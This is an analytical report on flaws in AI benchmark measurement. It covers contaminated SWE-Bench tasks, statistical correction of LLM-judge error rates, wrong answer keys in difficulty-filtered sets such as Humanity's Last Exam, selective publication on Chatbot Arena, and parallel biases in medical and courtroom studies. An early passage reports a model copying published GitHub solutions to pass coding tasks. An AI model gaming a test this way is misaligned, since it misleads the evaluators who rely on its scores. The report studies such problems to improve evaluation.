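A model may also have seen the published solution during training. In the February audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original solution or details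 of the description word for word. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro.

Exposure to published solutions and tests that enforce unstated requirements make each other's effect on scores worse. A model that remembers the published solution to a fair task has an advantage over an equally able model that doesn't, but both can pass. When the tests enforce an unstated requirement, remembering the solution may be the only reliable way to pass. As models improve and solve most of the fair tasks, these flawed tasks account for more of the difference between models' scores, and a higher score may reflect only more exposure.

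Models with internet access can look up the solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision by a team that includes developers of the original, reports that one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, which would be more than enough to explain a score of 80.3% if the model that earned it had similar access. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

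Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, or 66% in total. About half of these tasks had faults in the grading software or its setup, so the 66% is not a second estimate of OpenAI's 30%. In some, the grader ran an entire project's tests and ran out of memory. Where a task description omitted something that the tests require, the team added it. The repair was accepted only after a second engineer solved the task from the new description alone.

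After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so few false failures can remain. False passes may be more common, because the engineers removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests but wrote almost no new tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* had lowered systems' scores by an average of 16.5 points. Unless the 33 removed tasks included most of those with weak tests, some of Claude Opus 5's passes are false.

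### Correcting for a model judge's errors

Software tests can't mark an essay or medical advice, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. Like software tests, model judges pass some bad answers and fail some good ones. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for model judges.

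Let p be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct. The judge passes a share of these equal to its sensitivity. The other answers, a share of 1 − p, are wrong, and the judge passes a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so it passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 50% of the time then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models has shrunk from ten points to seven. The errors cancel for a model that is right two thirds of the time, and models better than that get scores that are too low. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 83%.

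To recover the true rate, the evaluator collects the terms that contain p and solves for it:

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, the judge will pass 62% of its answers on average. To recover the true accuracy, subtract the judge's pass rate on wrong answers and divide by the difference between its two pass rates, which gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 60%. The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

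With a good judge, the correction is often small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, an observed match rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but one of 5% falls to 2%, because most of the reported matches at that level are false. The same formula lowers Aggarwal and Hu's figure from 23.4% of flagged tasks to 22.5%.

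When a judge misses many faults, the measured fault rate can need a large correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in conversations between customers and an automated agent. If such a judge reports faults in 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 50%. In one batch the judge reported no faults, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

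### Why the corrected interval is wider

Dividing by J stretches the sampling error along with the score. The evaluator also has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by having people grade a sample of answers that the judge has graded too. This calibration sample has a sampling error of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include both sources of error in the variance of the corrected rate:

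[r(1 − r)/n + p² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀] / J².

Here r is the observed pass rate on n test answers, s₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ correct calibration answers, and s₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ wrong ones. For the model with a true rate of 60%, the formula gives these 95% margins of error:

| How the evaluator estimates the rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|
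| Judge's raw score on 1,000 answers | 3.0 points |
| Corrected score, error rates known exactly | 4.3 points |
| Corrected score, error rates estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers | 8.0 points |
| The same, with an unlimited number of test answers | 6.7 points |
| People grade 200 answers, no judge | 6.8 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. If the true rate were 50%, an interval around the judge's 55% would contain the true rate about 11% of the time. In simulations with a slightly worse judge and 200 calibration answers, Lee and colleagues found that the raw intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

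The last two rows of the table are almost equal, so this judge adds almost nothing to the 200 human grades needed to calibrate it. With unlimited test answers, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would cut the margin to 3.4 points, half the margin from the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on comparisons between chatbots and found that none was accurate enough to beat human grading on the same number of labels, though the strongest came close. On an easier set of comparisons, even a small judge was accurate enough.

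### Error rates that differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate for every model under comparison, unless the evaluator calibrates it separately for each. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, but the second model's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The observed rates are 62% and 66%. If the evaluator applies the first model's error rates to both, the corrected rates are 60% and 65.7%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 5.7.

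*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a set of difficult biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, where it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Calibrating for each model separately removed the false certainty, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference, another way of combining human and model grades, put Gemma ahead, but by about three times the true gap.

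A J of 0.09 is unusually bad. A judge like the one in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, with a J of 0.84, would magnify a difference in error rates by only about a fifth, but it would not remove the difference. Fiedler found that even in mathematics, where the judge did better and its accuracy did not differ clearly between the models, the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of 8.9 points.

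A judge's preference for its own answers is an obvious source of such differences. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without knowing which model had written which. Because some models may write better answers, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference was slightly weaker when the judges saw which model had written each answer.

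Part of a model's apparent preference for its own answers may have little to do with authorship. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to misjudge answers to it and to accept its own wrong answer as correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined earlier findings of self-preference with this in mind, and only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant. The cause matters for building a better judge, but a model still gains from grading itself whatever the cause. Judges also don't always favour related models. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers in six languages, found that its judge graded free-text answers most harshly when they came from the model its developers had built it on.

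Evidence on other preferences is mixed. Early model judges often favoured whichever answer came first, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that judges from 2026 hardly ever change their verdict when the answers swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one standard set of questions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had judges compare answers with longer versions of the same answers. Three clearly preferred the longer versions, a Claude model preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A wordy model could therefore score higher with one judge and lower with another, so evaluators have to test the judge they use.

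The error rates of software tests also differ between systems. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the leading system's score by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by 12.0. Under Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests, the top submissions would each pass between 33 and 60 more tasks. Correcting every system's score with the average sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 55% would not change their ranking, although both studies found that the ranking changes.

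### Calibration on the wrong cases

People often grade the calibration sample in advance, using answers from an earlier test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new test has a different share of right answers, because the formula treats right and wrong answers separately. The correction fails if the new answers are harder to judge. For example, specificity measured on obvious mistakes will be too high for a test whose mistakes are subtle.

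Yeom and colleagues measured how much a single judge can vary by having human reviewers grade a random sample of the answers it had graded. On two sets of short factual questions the judge was too strict, passing 5.7 and 7.7 points fewer answers than the reviewers. On multiple-choice questions it passed 66.0% of answers, while the reviewers passed 37.9%. About half of this difference arose because the reviewers also failed answers that chose the right option for the wrong reason, but the judge also accepted 55 answers that chose the wrong option. Calibrating the judge on the factual questions would probably have raised a multiple-choice score that was already much too high.

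The judge's marks also understated a difference between languages. When Yeom and colleagues compared the chosen option directly with the key, models scored 19.8 points higher on questions in English than on the same questions in Hindi. By the judge's marks, the gap was 3.8 points. If the judge's error rates had been the same in both languages, the gap would have shrunk only by about half, so it probably accepted wrong answers more often when the question was in Hindi. The team discarded the judge's marks for the multiple-choice questions and used the direct comparison, which agreed with the reviewers' reading of the chosen option 98% of the time.

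## Benchmarks with filtered or volunteered questions

The share of wrong answers in a benchmark's key depends partly on how its developers chose the questions. Many developers keep only questions that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

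Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate questions, or 5%, have wrong answer keys. A model fails 98% of these and 10% of the rest. If the benchmark keeps only the questions the model fails, it will contain 490 with wrong keys and 950 with correct ones, so 34% of its keys will be wrong. The share rises without any new mistakes because the filter removes 90% of the correctly keyed questions but only 2% of the others.

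Filtering multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by the ratio of the two failure rates, here 98% to 10%. A better model makes this ratio larger. Of the remaining keys, 9% would be wrong if the model failed half of the sound questions, and 72% would be wrong if it failed only 2% of the sound questions. Writing harder questions raises the failure rate on sound questions again, but writers are also more likely to get the answers to hard questions wrong.

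Guo's study of ImageNet found a strong effect, with wrong labels over five times as common among the images that every classifier missed as in the whole set. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) provides data for estimating the effect of a much weaker filter. It examines 508 questions that a model has to turn into database queries. An automatic test suite had rejected at least one answer from four models on 203 of the questions, and none on the other 305. Of the 203, reviewers checked all 73 that an AI review had flagged for a faulty reference answer and a random 40 of the other 130. They also checked a random 40 of the 305.

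The reviewers confirmed 40 of the 73 flags, and an estimated 17.5% of the references in the whole benchmark are faulty, plus or minus about five percentage points. This estimate and its standard error imply that the reviewers found 8 faults in the random sample of questions with rejected answers and 3 in the sample of questions without them. About a third of the 203 questions that some model failed would then have a faulty reference, compared with 8% of those that no model failed. These rates are rough because both samples are small, but a developer who kept only the 203 questions would nearly double the benchmark's error rate.

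### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question with an exact answer had to stump every model in a panel that included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 passed.

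If 5% of those attempts had wrong keys and 98% of these passed, about 3,400 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 26%, would have had wrong keys before any human review. The true starting rate is unknown. Contributors were offered up to $5,000 per question and co-authorship of the paper, which probably raised the rate, since a wrong key is an easy way to make every model fail. Human reviewers should have caught such mistakes, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

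In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human reviewers and an AI system that searches the literature. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

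The benchmark's developers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*. They had hired students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and removed or revised similar problems after the first round. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set. The rate was about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argue that FutureHouse's method resembles this single-reviewer rule, and that some reviewers didn't know of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that another reviewer knew.

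The developers also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders can't find them in the literature. That is a fair reason not to count every unsupported answer as wrong. But outsiders can't tell such answers from mistakes, and the filter tends to keep both kinds of question because models fail them. Even the lowest estimate, that 15.4% of the keys are wrong, is large for a test of leading models. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

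### A corrected version

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of faulty questions may be lower than the 73% that were revised or left uncertain, because the team admitted a question only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, and some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring.

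GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions with a revised wording or answer and 10.0 points on the full text-only set, so the revised questions must make up about 26% of the set. The gains of four other models give the same figure to within half a percentage point, and those of the remaining two give 24% and 29%. The last column of the table shows each model's score on the questions that the team didn't revise, calculated using the 26% figure.

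| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

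The errors had lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points, but correcting them did not change the models' ranking on the full set. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

After correction, the revised questions were easier than the others for most models, and much easier for Grok 4.1. A difficulty filter should produce this pattern, because it removes easy questions unless their answer keys are wrong. The pattern could also have other causes. The "other" questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. Models also proposed some of the repairs, and questions that models kept failing could go back to the experts, so the corrections may favour answers that models give.

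### The models used as the filter

A difficulty filter lowers every model's score, but it lowers the score of the model used for filtering most. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and 450 of these are the same questions. If a developer keeps only the 400 questions that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, even though the two models are equally good. A third model, closely related to A, also answers 600 correctly but shares 550 of them with A. It scores only 12.5%, because the filter removed those 550 questions.

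A model's success on a question is partly luck, so the filter models don't score exactly zero on HLE. If a model solves a question on 30% of tries, it has a 70% chance of failing a single filtering attempt, which lets the question through. It may then solve the same question in the test. The same kind of noise caused the matching error in the rebuilt ImageNet. On HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The *Nature* paper warns that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

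These scores are compatible with a penalty for the models used in the filter, but they are not enough to measure its size. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, almost the same as o1. If o1 lost marks by being in the filter, the comparison makes R1 look better relative to o1 than it is, but nobody can check this without the questions that the filter removed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, nearly twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that gain would have appeared even if the newer model were no more capable, provided it made different mistakes.

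Filtering also makes models look overconfident. If a model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. If a developer then keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model appears to be 80% confident and always wrong. On HLE, most models had a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, above 70%. At least for the models used to filter the questions, some of this error comes from the filtering. Wrong answer keys add to it, and corrections by Zhai and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error from 45% to 36%.

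After release, the HLE team also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to find online. Scale AI says that questions from a backup pool replaced some of them. Frontier models scored about the same before and after this change. But search had helped on the removed questions, so the filter disadvantages models with web access and could change how they rank against models without it.

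### Questions on which reviewers disagree

Dropping disputed questions usually raises scores, because the clearer questions that remain tend to be easier and have fewer wrong answer keys. Scores on the rebuilt ImageNet also rose when its developers kept the most recognisable images.

Filtering can also change what a test covers. Among the HLE questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, more than 92% of those in mathematics and biology were clearly well posed. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not determine whether roughly 70% of the questions were well posed. The team also limited its repairs to five technical fields where experts can reliably agree on an answer. Dropping all 689 uncertain questions would therefore increase the share of questions from fields with clear answers, in a test that is already 41% mathematics. This would favour models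 that are strong in those fields, so the ranking could change even if every remaining answer key were correct.

Reweighting by subject would restore the mix of subjects but not the kinds of question that reviewers find hard to judge. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, explain the general problem for image datasets, whose developers often set a quota for each class and then collect whatever they can find. Such a sample is reliable only if selection within each group is close to random and the cases left out resemble those included. They conclude that accuracy measured on such samples is highly unreliable and typically overestimates real-world accuracy. Filtering by difficulty deliberately makes selection within each group non-random, although HLE's filter lowers scores instead of inflating them.

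### Prompts and votes from volunteers

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023, gets both its questions and its grades from volunteers. A volunteer writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two AI models' scores determines how often one is expected to beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes.

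Visitors to Arena choose what to ask, so the scores describe their preferences on the prompts they happen to write. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular there. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this could help by training one version of a model without Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The second won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% for the first. Because ArenaHard uses the same kind of prompts, the gain doesn't show that the model would be better elsewhere.

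Developers have unequal access to these data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. On some days the site showed models from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of comparisons, ten times the highest rate for some other developers. Extra votes create a bias if the developer trains on the prompts and votes, but otherwise they only reduce the sampling error of a model's score. In December 2024 the operators published a policy of using a consistent sampling rate, but Singh and colleagues continued to see differences.

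The site had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and 64% of these were open-weight or open-source. Removing models can distort rankings because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each model's strength stays constant across comparisons. If visitors begin asking for more programming help, a model removed before the change keeps a score based on the old mix of prompts. The direction of the error depends on whether the model was better or worse at programming than its rivals.

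### Choosing which results to publish

The most widely discussed finding of Singh and colleagues is that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This practice would push published scores up even if the prompts and votes were a perfect sample.

If a developer submits ten equally good versions and each receives 3,000 votes against equally matched opponents, the standard error of each score is about 6 points. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would be about 10 points too high by luck. With 27 versions, the expected excess is about 13 points. These small advantages can decide the order of two closely matched models, and a developer who submits only one version doesn't get them.

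Singh and colleagues estimate a much larger gain, about 100 points for the best of ten versions. With 3,000 votes per version, luck can't produce a gain that large, so most of it would have to come from real differences in how much visitors liked the versions. If the developer releases the winning version, its higher score is mostly accurate, at least for people like the Arena's visitors. But the site did not guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard, and if they can't, the gain is an error because the score describes a model they don't have.

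Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of these models less often than others. They mainly propose publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would reveal selection among versions, but it would not affect which visitors write prompts and vote.

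### Runs left out of the score

An evaluator can also select cases after the test has started, by leaving out runs in which the model refused, admitted ignorance, crashed or ran out of time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) includes a human audit of 200 answers to factual questions. In ten of them, the model said that it didn't know or rejected the question's premise. The paper counts these as errors, whereas the strict rules of SimpleQA, a factual quiz, would mark them as "not attempted". If a model got 114 of the other 190 questions right, it would score 57% with the ten counted as errors and 60% with them left out.

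Larger differences in how often models decline to answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, while another declines 200 and gets 640 of the other 800 right. The second model leads 80% to 70% on attempted questions but trails 64% to 70% on all questions. Either figure may be useful, and a cautious user may prefer the model that is more reliable when it answers. But a table that mixes the two measures can rank models wrongly by either one.

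The effect of leaving out interrupted runs depends on why they were interrupted. If a server fails at random, leaving out the affected runs only makes the sample smaller. But hard tasks often take longer, so leaving out runs that reach a time limit tends to raise the score, especially for slow models. Counting every interrupted run as a failure can make the score too low, as when the grading software for SWE-Bench Pro ran out of memory.

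Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, reaches the time limit on 50 and gets 836 of the other 950 right. Leaving out the 50 unfinished tasks gives a score of 88%. Counting them as failures gives 83.6%, and if the model would have solved all of them with more time, its score would be 88.6%. Readers can calculate these lowest and highest possible scores when evaluators publish the number of excluded runs.

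## Unrepresentative cases, missing outcomes and stand-in labels in medicine and the courts

Medical researchers often have dozens of studies of the same kind of diagnostic test, some better designed than others. Comparing the results lets them estimate how much each design weakness changes a test's measured accuracy. Developers of AI benchmarks can rarely do this, because most benchmarks exist in only one version.

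Most of these comparisons use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a patient with the disease tests positive divided by the odds that a patient without it does. A higher ratio means a better test. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, sick patients test positive with odds of 4 to 1 and healthy ones with odds of 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16.

*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of tests. Some used a case-control design, recruiting people known to have the disease and a separate group of controls. Others tested a clinical population, the patients doctors see in practice. Odds ratios were 3.0 times as high in the case-control studies as in the clinical ones (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

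*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this result as a threefold overestimate of performance, which makes the change sound larger than it is. Tripling the odds ratio would raise a sensitivity and specificity of 80% to about 87% each. The error is still large, because the inflated figures leave out more than a third of the test's mistakes.

A second group, which shared one member with the first, did a similar analysis of 487 studies in 2006. Odds ratios were 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, enough to raise both sensitivity and specificity from 80% to 90%. But only five studies made that comparison, and the 95% interval of 0.6 to 37 is too wide to rule out no effect. The evidence on milder flaws was firmer. The ratio was 50% higher in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively and 60% higher in those that collected their data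 retrospectively.

Selecting patients by referral had the opposite effect. The odds ratio was half as high in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that chose them by symptoms. This is likely because doctors don't refer the easy cases, where they can already tell whether the patient is ill. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences may explain part of each effect.

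### Spectrum bias

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem behind the case-control results. A test can look more accurate than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Early optimism about a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with bowel cancer, had given way to disillusionment. They thought that studying a broader range of patients, and diagnosing them independently of the test, might have prevented both.

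The bias arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of diabetes, defined as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. A small measurement error can put a patient whose true level is 7.2 below the threshold, but it will hardly ever do so for a patient at 12. A study that compares hospital patients with healthy volunteers has few people near the threshold, so it leaves out most of the cases the test would get wrong.

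Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study and 50% based on the second. The 78% figure accounts for how rare the infection is, but it is still wrong because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change.

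*Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (2021) measured the effect in an AI system that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from electrocardiograms. When the researchers trained and tested it only on patients with severe stenosis and patients with none, its sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. When they added patients with milder stenosis, who don't count as severe cases, sensitivity barely changed (83%) but specificity fell to 73%. This means the false alarm rate among patients without severe stenosis rose from 16% to 27%.

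The easy test cases seem to have mattered more than the easy training cases. On the clear cases alone, the first version of the system had an area under the curve (the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it) of 0.91. On the whole range of patients, the first version scored 0.86, and a second version trained on that range scored only 0.87.

Developers of commercial systems may create the same bias unintentionally. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) warns that vendors' collections of chest X-rays may contain more obvious disease, or better images, than a screening programme would. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), by contrast, found little sign of this bias when it pooled studies of a genetic test. Accuracy hardly changed after it dropped the four studies that had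 used separate control groups. However, only five studies remained, with a 95% interval for sensitivity of 59% to 92%, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

### Verification bias

A study can enrol the right patients and still be biased if only some of them have the definitive test. For prostate cancer that test is a biopsy, which doctors recommend only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above a threshold. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* calls such selective referral good clinical practice but a bad starting point for research.

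In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Everyone with a positive result gets the definitive test, but only a random tenth of those with a negative result do.

| | All 1,000 patients | Patients who had the definitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, positive result | 80 | 80 |
| Diseased, negative result | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, positive result | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, negative result | 810 | 81 |
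| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 80/82 = 98% |
| Specificity | 810/900 = 90% | 81/171 = 47% |

Sensitivity goes up because most of the missed cases have dropped out of the calculation, and specificity goes down because most of the correctly cleared patients have too. The diagnostic odds ratio is 36 in both columns, which may be why the 2006 comparison of study designs found no consistent effect of incomplete verification.

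The usual correction, from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, uses the verified patients with each test result to estimate how many of the unverified patients with that result have the disease. In the example, 2 of the 83 verified patients with negative results (2.4%) have the disease. Applying that rate to all 830 patients with negative results gives 20 diseased and 810 healthy, which restores the true sensitivity and specificity. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* shows how to extend the correction to patients who take several screening tests.

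The correction can be large. When *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied it to a needle test for breast cancer, estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%. Estimated specificity stayed above 99% because the test gave almost no false alarms in either group.

Begg and Greenes' method assumes that patients with the same test result are equally likely to have the disease whether or not they had the definitive test. Doctors can easily violate this assumption by sending patients with worrying symptoms for a biopsy despite a negative result. If the 83 verified patients included 10 of the 20 missed cases, the correction would estimate 100 missed cases in total and a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure would be 89%, much closer to the true 80%. Correcting separately within each symptom group would help, but only for symptoms that were recorded.

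Chance can also distort the corrected sensitivity when the test misses few cases. Even if doctors choose the tenth of patients at random, there is about a 12% chance that it includes none of the 20 missed cases, which makes the corrected sensitivity 100%. The corrected sensitivity is 89% if the tenth includes one missed case and 73% if it includes three.

Some researchers instead give patients with negative results a different check, such as waiting to see whether they fall ill. This can also make the test look more accurate than it is if the second check misses disease that a biopsy would have found. Lijmer and colleagues found that odds ratios were 2.2 times as high in studies that used different definitive tests for positive and negative results as in studies that used the same one for everybody.

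A cancer registry can reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that only seven linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening, so a cancer missed by both the AI system and the radiologists could not lower the measured sensitivity of either. Audits of answer keys have the same weakness when they check only the questions that a model got wrong, as described earlier.

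### Selective labels in courts and lending

Researchers can pay for extra biopsies, but they can't find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Judges' decisions determine which outcomes are observed, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve.

Missing outcomes can make a poor decision rule look good. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, and 100 have relatives in the courtroom. The judge can see the relatives, but the data don't include them. If released, 10% of the defendants with relatives present would miss their trial, compared with 50% of the others. If the judge releases only those with relatives present, the data show that 10% of released defendants with this record miss their trial. An algorithm might therefore recommend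 releasing all 200, of whom 30% would miss their trial.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 90 of those 700 miss their trial. To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, the researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk and removes the 200 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all known. If 70 of them missed their trial, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

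*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also used differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce misconduct before trial by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

The method, called contraction, depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. If the lenient judge handles mostly minor charges, the algorithm is choosing from an easier group than the strict judge faced. Contraction also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. With enough judges, a researcher can extrapolate from their release rates to a judge who releases everyone, but no data exist for release rates above the most lenient judge's.

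Contraction also counts the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed as jailed by the algorithm, so the algorithm benefits from anything the judge noticed about them. This matters little if the judge released 90% of defendants. But if the most lenient judge released only 72%, an algorithm tested at a 70% release rate would take nearly all its decisions from that judge.

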